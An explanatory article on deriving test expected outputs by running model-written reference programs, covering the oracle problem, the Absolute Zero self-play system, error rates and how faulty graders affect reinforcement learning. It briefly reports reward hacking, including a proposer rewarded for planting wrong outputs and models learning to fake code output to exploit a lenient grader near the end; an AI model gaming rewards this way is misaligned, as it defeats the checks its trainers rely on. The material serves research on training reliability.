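# Computing test expectations by running model-written reference programs

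## What does it mean to compute a test's expected output by running a program?

Training AI models to write code requires many programming tasks, each with tests. The simplest test is an input and an expected output, the value a solution must return on that input to pass. For a sorting function, the input might be the list 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 1, 2, 3. Working out expected outputs by hand is slow, so some systems have a language model write a program for the task, called a reference program. They then run it on the chosen inputs and use the results as the expected outputs. Running the program does not show whether it does what the task's author intended.

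### Predicting an output and computing one

Inputs are the easier part of a test to write, and a model can produce hundreds of plausible ones. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a test also needs a judgment of whether the observed output is correct. A model can get that judgment wrong.

A model can supply a test's expected output in two ways. It can predict the output by reasoning through the task and the input, or it can write a program for the task and leave the calculation to the interpreter, the software that executes code. In *DuET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) write the second way as f(d, i) = e(g(d), i), where d is the description of the problem, i is the input, g is the model turning the description into a program, and e is running that program on the input. Because e is mechanical, the model can misunderstand the problem only in g.

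Han and colleagues compared the two on 76 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, taking a majority among repeated answers in both cases. Running generated code raised the share of correct outputs from 34.0% to 46.3% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and from 72.4% to 74.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. For Mistral Large it lowered the share, from 59.2% to 55.7%. (These are 2024 models, and the levels are out of date.)

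Han and colleagues also sorted the GPT-4 Turbo results by whether the generated code was correct on all the test inputs. When it was, running it gave the right output 100% of the time, by definition. On those same problems, the model was right only 86.7% of the time when it wrote the method as pseudocode and worked through the steps in its own reasoning, which they attribute to errors in the simulated execution. When the code was wrong on at least one input, running it still gave the right output 39.4% of the time, because a faulty program can return the right value on many inputs.

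### Proposer, solver and reward

Training systems of this kind have two roles. The proposer writes the task, including the reference program and the inputs. The solver attempts the task and receives a grade. One model can play both roles under different prompts, as in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

The grade is used in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can grade an attempt by comparing it with a known answer, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhao and colleagues write its objective as the expected value of r(y, y\*), where y is the model's answer and y\* is the known answer. In the simplest case, r is 1 if y equals y\* and 0 otherwise. When the task is to write a program, the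 solver earns the reward only if its program returns the expected output on every test input.

The formula doesn't depend on where y\* came from. If y\* is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer as strongly as it would have rewarded the right one, and a solver that understood the task gets no reward. This problem differs from the more familiar one of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job, because a wrong expected output misdirects even a solver that isn't trying to game the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes the test suite as the proxy that coding agents can game through reward hacking.

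### The intended task, the statement and the reference program

People usually use "the task" to refer to three separate things, which the author hopes will agree. The intended task is what the author meant to ask, whether or not anyone wrote it down correctly. The statement is the natural-language text that the solver reads. The reference program is the code that is run to produce the expected output.

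Suppose the intended task is to count the different words in a sentence, with "The" and "the" counting as one word. The proposer writes the statement "Return the number of different words in the text", and then this program:

```python
def count_words(text):
    words = text.split()
    return len(set(words))
```

The second line splits the text at spaces. The third removes repeats and counts what remains. On the input "The cat saw the dog", the program returns 5 because Python treats "The" and "the" as different strings, so 5 becomes the expected output. That value accurately records what the program does, and anyone who reruns it will get the same result, but the correct answer to the intended task is 4.

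A solver that converts the text to lower case first will return 4 and fail the test. The statement doesn't mention capitals, so a reader could defend either number. If the proposer had added "ignoring upper and lower case", the statement would match the intended task but contradict the program, which would still return 5. The program also returns 5 for "A cat saw the dog", but there 5 is correct, so a test on that input alone would not have revealed the error.

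Running a program p on an input i establishes that the output o equals p(i), provided that p behaves the same way each time. It does not establish that p computes the intended function, or that the statement describes p. This doesn't matter for tasks where the solver only has to say what a given program returns on a given input, because p(i) is then the correct answer. When the solver has to work from a statement, p(i) may not be the answer the statement calls for.

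### The oracle problem

Software testers knew this difficulty long before language models. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. In a 1981 passage that DevelopSense reproduces, Howden wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal requirements documents. The mechanism is external in that it comes from outside the program under test.

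Barr and colleagues make the idea precise by positing a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. They concede that G is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. A practical oracle D is sound if G accepts everything D accepts, and complete if D accepts everything G accepts. An oracle built from a faulty reference program can be both unsound and incomplete on a single input. In the word-counting example, it accepts 5, which G rejects, and rejects 4, which G accepts.

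Later work uses "ground truth" more loosely. Zhao and colleagues grade the solver against a "ground-truth answer" that their system gets by executing a program. In Barr and colleagues' sense, that output is ground truth only if the question is about the program itself.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with formal specifications and 245 with what they call derived oracles, which testers extract from other material such as documentation, an earlier version of the software or a second implementation. The rest dealt with obvious failures such as crashes, or with reducing human effort where no automatic oracle exists. A model-written reference program is a derived oracle and resembles two older kinds.

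### A second program as a stand-in for the right answer

Davis and Weyuker introduced the pseudo-oracle in 1981 for testing programs that people write because they do not know the answer, such as a program to find the ten-thousandth prime number. The tester of such a program has no known answer to check its output against. A pseudo-oracle is a second program for the same job, produced independently, for instance by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the results.

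If the two programs' outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and somebody has to find out which. If the outputs match, either both programs are right or both contain the same mistake, so the value of the comparison depends on how independently the programs were written.

Training from a reference program changes this arrangement in two ways. First, the reference program's output decides the grade, so every disagreement counts against the solver instead of starting an investigation. Second, the same model may have written both programs, which would make their independence doubtful.

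Han and colleagues ran into something like the second difficulty when they used tests to choose among 20 candidate programs that Llama-3.1-8B had written for each problem. A program picked without filtering was correct 33.9% of the time. Filtering with outputs that the model had predicted directly raised this to 54.2%, while filtering with outputs computed by running generated code raised it only to 48.6%, even though running code had given this model more accurate outputs. They hypothesize that outputs taken from the candidate programs are a poor basis for ranking those programs, because there is little to filter out when most candidates are correct, and the computed outputs are wrong when most candidates are wrong.

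### Tests that record what the code does

The other related technique is the regression test, which checks that a change to software has not broken something that used to work. Barr and colleagues note that it assumes the previous version can serve as the oracle. Feathers (2002) states this assumption openly in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, where correct behaviour for old code without tests means whatever the code "did yesterday", regardless of any external standard.

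In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers starts with a badly written function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. The programmer writes a test that calls the function on "plain text" and uses null as a dummy expected value. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned "plain text". The programmer pastes that value into the test, which now passes. Feathers admits that this feels like cheating. When the input is a bare pair of angle brackets, the function returns an empty string, and Feathers asks whether this is a bug. The answer depends on context that the code does not contain. Tests of this kind document what the system actually does, which Feathers contrasts with checking for what one wishes it did.

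*Augmenting Automatically Generated Unit-Test Suites with Regression Oracle Checking* (Xie, 2006) presents Orstra, a tool that automates the copying of a program's results into its tests. Orstra runs tests that have inputs but no expected outputs, captures the returned values and the state of the objects involved, and adds these to the tests as assertions. After a test pushes one element onto a stack, for example, Orstra adds assertions that the stack is not empty and holds one element. Xie lists bug fixes among the harmless changes that complicate the method, because a fix can trigger a failure in an assertion that recorded the buggy behaviour.

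A system does the same with a reference program, running the code and storing its output as the expected value, but the justification does not carry over so easily. Feathers wants to preserve old behaviour because people have come to depend on it, and describes users who complained after a bug fix removed something they considered a feature. Nobody depends on a program that a model has just written, so there is no comparable reason to treat its behaviour as correct.

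How often recorded behaviour is faulty depends on the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured this for model-written tests in three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers planted small artificial faults in 145 past pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project), keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. A model then wrote tests from the old code and the faulty new code without seeing the correct version, and had up to six turns to get each test to pass. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault.

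Part of this imbalance follows from the procedure. Test generators normally accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given, and a test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The revealing tests in the count are ones that the model failed to make pass within its six turns. Existing generators would have discarded them, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the study. The study also used planted faults instead of real bugs. Still, after several later commits, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests continued to pass only on the faulty code.

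### Tasks written by models

Researchers first used language models in this area to write tests for problems that people had set. In 2022, AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, generated test inputs but not their expected outputs. CodeT also predicted the outputs, and ranked candidate programs by how well they agreed with the generated tests. In 2024, TestChain had the model write code and computed the outputs by running it in an interpreter, rather than having the model predict them. Meanwhile, researchers began using test results to train models. CodeRL, which *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) cites as a 2022 example, used them in reinforcement learning and trained a second model to predict whether a program was correct.

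Researchers then had models write the problems too. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles, each defined by a short checking program instead of an English description, because they considered English descriptions ambiguous and hard to verify. Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a single model propose programs and inputs, used Python to compute the outputs, and trained the model on the results without any outside data.

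Some current systems still check the reference program against something a person wrote. In *Solvita* (2026), which works on contest problems, the reference program must reproduce all the sample outputs published with a problem before the system certifies tests on new inputs. Those samples are external in Howden's sense, and a program based on a misreading of the problem may fail on them. A task that a proposer invents from nothing has no such samples. When the solver in *Absolute Zero* has to write a program, it receives some input-output pairs and a message describing the reference program. The interpreter has checked the pairs, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on the message.

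## How does one executed program become three kinds of training task?

Running a program on an input produces a record of the program, the input and the output. If a system hides one of these, recovering it from the other two becomes a training task with a checkable answer. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, builds all its training material this way.

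### Hiding one part of the record

Zhao and colleagues call the record a triplet and write it (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input, and o = p(i) is the output that Python returned. They name the three kinds of task after kinds of reasoning:

- In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In an abduction task, the solver receives the program and the output and finds an input that produces it.
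- In an induction task, the solver receives some input-output pairs and a message about the program, and writes a program that also fits pairs it has not seen.

Deduction and abduction tasks include the program in the question, so the program's actual behaviour determines the answer. In an induction task, the solver is not shown the program. The message serves as the task statement because it is the only text describing what the program should do, but that description can be wrong.

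### From a one-line function to a stock of programs

Training starts from a single triplet whose program is the identity function, which returns its argument unchanged. Zhao and colleagues chose the simplest program they could, and note that the model could have started without one.

Before training, the model writes more programs and inputs, with up to six existing triplets in its prompt as examples. Python runs each program, and the system stores the valid triplets in a buffer, a growing collection of past tasks. This seeding stops at four times the batch size, or 256 triplets for a batch of 64. The deduction and abduction buffers both start as copies of this set. To fill the induction buffer, the system takes programs from the same set and has the model write inputs and messages for them.

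Each training step then has a proposing phase and a solving phase. For a deduction or abduction task, the proposer sees six past triplets drawn at random and must write something different. The prompt specifies a function named f and exactly one test input, and the function should change the data enough times in succession that the solver needs a long chain of reasoning. Python, rather than the proposer, computes the output after checks for errors, banned modules and results that change between runs.

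Proposals for deduction and abduction have the same form, so only the prompt's wording separates them. The published prompts appear to have swapped one of their evaluation criteria, since the abduction prompt lists the difficulty of predicting the output and the deduction prompt lists the difficulty of predicting the input.

For induction, the system draws a program from the deduction and abduction buffers instead of having the proposer write one. The proposer writes ten inputs for the program and a message to the solver. The message can take any form, including a coding question or a plain description, as long as it doesn't contain the program. Python computes the ten outputs, and the system accepts the task only if the program runs successfully on every input. The solver sees the first five input-output pairs and the message.

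Zhao and colleagues include the message because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of pairs. They hide half the pairs to discourage solutions that only list the known cases.

Every valid task enters its buffer, whatever reward it later receives. When the proposer produces too few valid tasks for a batch, the system fills the rest with older ones from the buffer. An induction task with a misleading message can therefore reappear in a later batch.

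The choice of seed seems to matter little for coding. When Zhao and colleagues started from LeetCode, a collection of human-written programming problems, coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at roughly the same point as in the standard set-up. Maths scores ended lower.

### One program in all three forms

Zhao and colleagues print an induction task that the model proposed during training. Its program, slightly shortened, is:

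```python
def f(numbers):
    value = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(value[n] for n in numbers)
```

The program replaces each number in a list with another number and adds up the results. A 0 counts as 2, a 1 counts as 3, and so on.

In a deduction task, the solver would see this program and an input such as [3, 0, 2, 4]. It would look up 0, 2, 1 and 4, add them, and answer 7. Python would compare that answer with the stored output.

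In an abduction task, the solver would get the program and the output 7, and would have to find a list that produces 7. The list [3, 0, 2, 4] works, but so do [4, 1] and [2, 2, 0, 1]. The system runs the program on the solver's list and accepts any list that gives 7.

For the induction task, the proposer wrote ten inputs, and Python returned these outputs:

| Pairs the solver sees | Hidden pairs |
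| --- | --- |
| [0] → 2 | [1, 1, 1] → 9 |
| [1, 2, 3] → 4 | [2, 2, 0, 1] → 7 |
| [4, 1] → 7 | [3, 4, 2] → 5 |
| [2, 1, 0] → 6 | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] → 10 |
| [3, 0, 2, 4] → 7 | [1, 2, 3, 0, 4] → 10 |

The proposer's message to the solver described the function only as taking a list of integers and returning one integer, and included a request to work out the rule. The description is accurate but adds almost no information to the pairs.

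The five visible pairs happen to be enough if the solver guesses that each number has a fixed value and that the function adds the values. If the values are v0 to v4, the first pair gives v0 = 2. The fourth pair gives v1 + v2 = 4, which combined with the second pair gives v3 = 0. The third pair gives v1 + v4 = 7, and the fifth gives v2 + v4 = 5. The only solution is v1 = 3, v2 = 1 and v4 = 4, which matches the program. A solver that only listed the five visible cases would fail on all the hidden ones.

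The system doesn't check in advance that the visible pairs determine the rule. Five pairs of the form [0] → 2 would also have counted as valid when executed, but would have left v1 to v4 unknown.

Other messages give the solver much more information. In a second printed example, the solver receives instructions to sort a list of n numbers, multiply the element at position i by n − i, and add the results. Python counts positions from 0, so [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20, which is the expected output. The solver at first used the wrong multipliers, got 10, and suggested that the expected outputs contained an error. It still wrote a correct program. At the end it listed 13 as the "corrected" output for [1, 2, 2, 3], although its own program and the reference program both return 17. The grade depends only on running the submitted program, so these arithmetic errors did not affect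 it.

### The two rewards

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver attempts each proposed task eight times, and the solve rate s is the fraction of those attempts that the system grades correct. The reward is then:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
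- 1 − s otherwise

The proposer earns 0.875 for one success in eight, 0.5 for four, and 0.125 for seven. A proposal that fails the validity checks counts as a formatting error and earns −1.

The formula gives the highest reward for a task that the solver completes only once in eight attempts, and no reward if the solver fails every time, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate. If the solver has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66), and the proposer will get 0. Most of the rest of the time, the proposer will get 0.875.

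The system uses both rewards to update the shared model. It first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than comparable ones, by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each of the six combinations of role and task type, so a correct answer to an induction task is compared with other induction answers, which may be harder to get right than deduction answers.

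Neither reward has a term for whether the message describes the program. A poor message can affect them only by changing the solve rate.

### Scores before and after training

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the resulting models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which they used for training. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the maths average.

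| Starting model | Coding | Maths | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

(The paper is slightly inconsistent about two of the gains. Its text gives 10.2 points for the 7B coder model and 13.2 for the 14B one, while a table gives 10.5 and 13.5. The start and end scores agree with the text.)

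The 7B coder model scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size in the comparison, which had been trained on 57,000 curated problems. On maths alone, it scored 39.1, well below the 45.8 of the best model trained on curated maths data. These are 2024 models and their scores are low by current standards, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves.

Surprisingly, practice on small Python functions raised maths scores more than coding scores. Some of the individual maths gains come from very few problems, though. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 7B coder model rose from 6.7% to 20.0% by solving six problems instead of two. Coding scores rose by 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench but only 0.3 on MBPP+, a set of basic programming exercises.

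### Which parts of the system produced the gain

Zhao and colleagues retrained the plain Qwen2.5-7B model with parts of the system missing to find out what each part contributed. The model scored 39.8 overall before this training.

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction, no induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
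| No past triplets in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Solver trained, proposer untrained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Deduction alone produced 3.5 points of the full 7.0-point gain. Adding abduction brought another 0.5 points, and adding induction brought a further 3.0.

So induction tasks seem to help, at least in maths, but it is unclear why. They are the only tasks in which the solver writes a program, yet the coding average varied by only one point across all five versions, and practice at writing programs would probably affect coding scores most. Zhao and colleagues did not train on induction alone, or on deduction and induction without abduction, so the benefit could also come from a wider mix of tasks. A fourth kind of task, in which the solver predicted which error a faulty program would raise, made no noticeable difference.

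In another experiment, they removed the comments from programs before showing them to the solver, expecting this to make the tasks usefully harder, but performance dropped significantly. They attribute the drop to the loss of hints that the proposer had passed to the solver through comments, which had made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. This suggests that the text accompanying a program affects training, even in tasks where the program alone determines the answer.

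These results don't show how many tasks were correct. The scores measure how well the trained model does on problems that people wrote, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many messages misdescribed their programs. Induction could have produced its 3.0-point gain even if many messages were wrong, because the visible pairs still accurately record what the program does and a solver can learn to rely on them.

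More generally, a higher score also shouldn't be treated as evidence that the tasks are correct. In a post on the forum LessWrong about a small replication, Wingard points to 2025 results in which Qwen models improved under spurious rewards, which don't track whether an answer is right. If Qwen models can improve that way, their gains here don't show that the expected answers were the intended ones. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model from another family, gained 3.2 points.

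### What happened when others ran it

Other groups have reproduced the basic improvement. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the public code on four base models that Zhao and colleagues had not used, and tested them on maths and general reasoning. The average score rose from 35.8 to 40.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 43.0 to 46.5 for Qwen3-8B, from 14.7 to 21.7 for OctoThinker-3B, and from 20.5 to 29.4 for OctoThinker-8B. They were comparing the method with their own system, which draws questions from a large collection of documents and scored higher on all four models, so they had no obvious reason to overstate the method's gains.

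*CompassPlay* (2026) reports a closer replication, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and three random seeds. The coding average rose from 46.6 to 56.9 and the maths average from 40.5 to 47.7, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.7 and 1.1 respectively. The benchmarks differ from the original ones, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. Two of the three coding benchmarks also involve predicting the input or output of a given program, which the model had been trained to do.

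The same experiments cast some doubt on the value of training the proposer, because most of the gain in both studies came from training the solver. In the original ablation, training the proposer added 0.4 points on coding and 2.4 on maths. In *CompassPlay*, a run that trained only the solver scored 55.0 on coding, 1.9 points below the full system, and 48.0 on maths, 0.3 points above it, though this comparison rests on a single solver-only run. The proposer's small contribution therefore appeared mainly on maths in the first study and only on coding in the second.

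Researchers also disagree about the shape of the proposer's reward. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced 1 − s with a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. Liu, Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison in their document-based system, where the overall score was higher with a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half (44.9) than with 1 − s (40.7). The best target probably depends on the rest of the system.

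*CompassPlay* proposes no longer measuring a task's value by its solve rate, because a model can learn different things from two equally hard tasks. Its reward compares the direction in which a task would change the model with the direction in which a set of 32 maths problems would. This added 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths over the original reward, but it uses outside problems.

Chae and colleagues also asked whether the training gives the model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. They sampled k answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. The trained models solved more problems than their starting models when k was small but fewer when k was large, although the difference at large k was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already find with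 enough tries.

They support this with a theorem that an answer with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability, because the training only adjusts the probabilities of answers the model produces. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, which limits what the theorem rules out in practice. The version for very small probabilities bounds their growth by a constant factor per training step. If that factor is above 1, the bound would allow a large increase over hundreds of steps.

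Their results fit the original account well on one point. They took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the trained model and its starting model each attempt every task eight times. Tasks from later stages were harder.

The replication that Wingard describes was much smaller. Three people spent about five days on it, using a 3B model and replacing general Python functions with one narrow family of problems about inverses modulo a prime. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about ten points over 200 epochs. But for most of that time the model formatted its proposals incorrectly, so the system used problems that the team had generated beforehand. Accuracy dropped when the proposals became usable, around step 180. The ten-point gain is therefore weak evidence about learning from self-written tasks.

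In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much reusable structure a model has to absorb to predict each kind of task data. They did this by adding up how much worse the model's predictions were during training than at the end. Induction data contained substantially more of this structure than deduction or abduction data, which fits the ablation. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising. They describe the experiments as small and the measure as not yet widely validated, and caution that structure in the data need not be useful for any task.

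### Before and after Absolute Zero

Researchers were asking models to predict what programs do before anyone had models write the programs for their own training. The CRUXEval benchmark (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) has one part in which the model predicts a program's output (deduction) and another in which it predicts an input (abduction). Zhao and colleagues used both parts to track their models' progress. The 7B and 14B coder models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model had levelled off. CodeI/O (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used code input and output prediction to condense patterns of reasoning.

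This line of work continued into late 2026. In September, *CompassPlay* kept the three task types and both parts of CRUXEval, and changed only the proposer's reward. In October, *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) used Absolute Zero as one of seven baselines for a new training method, on the base models Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. The published runs have stayed small. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models gained more, but that trend comes from only three coder models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

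## Which errors does execution remove, and which does it keep?

Running a reference program removes a model's calculation errors but not errors that come from misunderstanding the task. How much execution helps therefore depends on how often models miscalculate and how much harm the remaining errors do in training.

### How accurately do models predict outputs?

If a model can see the program, it has no task to misunderstand, so any wrong output is a calculation error that an interpreter would not make. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models the source code and an input for 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, and did not let them run anything. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, predicted 93.0% of the outputs on inputs that led to short runs and 77.0% on inputs that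 led to longer runs of the same programs. At minimum reasoning effort, it predicted 46.2% and 32.9%, respectively.

When a model writes tests from the problem statement alone, wrong expected outputs can also come from misunderstanding the problem. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) had models write tests for 170 basic Python problems. GPT-4o gave the right expected output 57% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 64%. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-14B's tests were right 73% of the time for MBPP's basic exercises, but only 36% for LiveCodeBench and 21% for problems from the contest site Codeforces. Training the model to write tests that separate correct programs from faulty ones raised these figures to 92%, 81% and 82%, but the training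 relied on existing correct tests.

Newer models do much better. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had coding agents write whole test suites for 165 command-line applications from a detailed specification. A test counted as valid if it passed on the real application. Claude Opus 5 reached 96.1% and GPT-6 Astra 94.3%. The agents could run code, so these scores don't measure prediction alone, and Opus 5 seems to have tried to build its own version of the application in 149 of the 165 cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4 and still reached 94.4%.

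The specifications were also unusually good, because the researchers had revised them until fewer than 5% of the failures in generated tests came from the specification. On 30 applications that their developers had documented extensively, Sol's validity was 86.7% with the researchers' specification and 75.4% with the developers' documentation.

Execution can also introduce errors, because a model may choose the right method but code it incorrectly. On the problems where GPT-4 Turbo's code was faulty, Han and colleagues found that having the model reason through pseudocode gave the right output 53.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for running the code.

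### Self-Questioning Language Models

Some training systems use predicted outputs anyway. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) start from a single prompt that names a topic. For coding, the proposer writes a problem in the style of an easy LeetCode exercise, with five test inputs and their expected outputs but no reference program. The solver's reward is the fraction of the five tests its program passes.

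They considered having the proposer supply a solution to compare with the solver's answer, but saw "no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's". Both roles start from the same pretrained model and share weights in their experiments, so each is as likely to be wrong as the other. For arithmetic and algebra, they take the solver's most common answer as correct. For coding, they use tests because checking a program is often easier than writing one.

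That argument applies better to running tests than to writing them. To write the expected output for an input, the proposer has to solve the problem for that input. This may be easier than writing a general program, but the proposer can still make mistakes, and the method does not check the five outputs.

The proposer gets a reward of 1 if the solver passes some but not all of the tests, and 0 otherwise. When the solver's program is correct, this rewards the proposer for making a mistake. Suppose there are five tests. If all five expected outputs are right, the program passes every test and the proposer gets 0. If one is wrong, the program passes four and the proposer gets 1.

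The training still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 Codeforces problems, or about nine more problems solved. The 39.1% averages the best score from each of three runs, so it is somewhat inflated. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps converging on the same wrong answer cannot correct itself without outside guidance.

### From single outputs to whole suites

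Small error rates matter more when a solver has to pass every test. If each expected output is independently right with probability p, all n outputs in a suite are right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 0.35, so a correct solution fails about two in three such suites.

| Outputs right | 5 tests all right | 10 tests all right | 100 tests all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
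| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 96% | 82% | 66% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

Even the best current models will probably make at least one mistake when predicting the outputs for a long test suite. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed reduces the effect of such mistakes. In the second row, a correct program would score 0.9 on average instead of usually scoring 0.

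The same formula applies to a reference program that is wrong on 3% of inputs. The chance that it is wrong on at least one of ten random inputs is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. This is better than the 65% for predictions that are right 90% of the time, but mostly because 3% is a lower error rate than 10%.

The number of error-free test suites also depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose 10% of all expected outputs are wrong. If the errors are independent, 35% of ten-test suites have no errors. If instead one reference program in ten is wrong on every input and the rest are always right, 90% of suites have no errors, and every expected output in the other 10% is wrong. Real reference programs fall between these cases, since a program can be right on ordinary inputs and wrong on unusual ones.

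Predicted outputs aren't fully independent either. When Prasad and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B for inputs that would expose a bug in a given faulty program, the share of inputs that did so rose from 26% to 40%, but the share of expected outputs that were correct fell from 57% to 41%. The model made more mistakes on the inputs that were most useful. GPT-4o didn't show this trade-off.

### Scattered and consistent errors

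Prediction errors tend to be inconsistent from one input to the next. In the word-counting task, a model predicting outputs might give 4 for "The cat saw the dog", which is right, and 5 for "The dog saw the cat". No sensible counting rule gives both, because the sentences contain the same words. A solver can't learn anything general from the mistake, and its correct program fails the test.

The faulty reference program counts "The" and "the" separately and returns 5 for both sentences, so its outputs are consistent with each other. A solver that makes the same distinction passes every test. If the proposer often makes this mistake, the solver will see the same rule in many tasks and can learn to apply it by default.

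A theorem by Wang and colleagues helps to show why this matters. They compare a correct solution with a wrong one by counting how many generated tests each passes. Let a be the share of tests that are right, b the chance that the wrong solution passes a right test, and c the chance that it passes a wrong test. They assume that the correct solution passes every right test and no wrong ones. Its average lead per test is then:

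μ = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)c

If μ is above 0, the correct solution almost certainly comes out ahead once there are enough tests.

When errors are scattered, c is small because a wrong solution rarely happens to match a wrong prediction. In one experiment, b was 36.5% and c was 9.1%. At those rates, μ stays positive as long as more than about one test in eight is right, so counting passes can work even when most tests are wrong.

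Suppose that the tests come from a faulty reference program and the wrong solution contains the same fault. The wrong solution then passes every test, so b and c are both 1, and μ = −(1 − a). This is negative whenever the reference program makes any mistakes. At a 3% error rate, the faulty solution passes on average 0.03 more tests than the correct one for each test in the suite, and adding tests makes it more certain to score higher. If the reward requires passing all ten tests, the faulty solution always earns it and the correct one earns it 74% of the time.

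Filtering tasks by solve rate is also more likely to remove scattered errors than consistent ones. A scattered error usually makes a task impossible, so every attempt fails and the proposer in *Absolute Zero* receives no reward for the task. A consistent error leaves the task solvable for any solver that makes the same mistake, so it can pass for a good task of moderate difficulty.

Consistent errors also make tests worse at finding bugs. In an experiment cited by Charoosaei and colleagues, which used small functions, writing the tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%.

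### What the errors do in training

Researchers have mostly studied this question by deliberately corrupting a grader. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly correct. A systematic error depends on the question and the content of the answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

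In one experiment, two small models were trained to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random grading errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, the models stopped improving early, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output.

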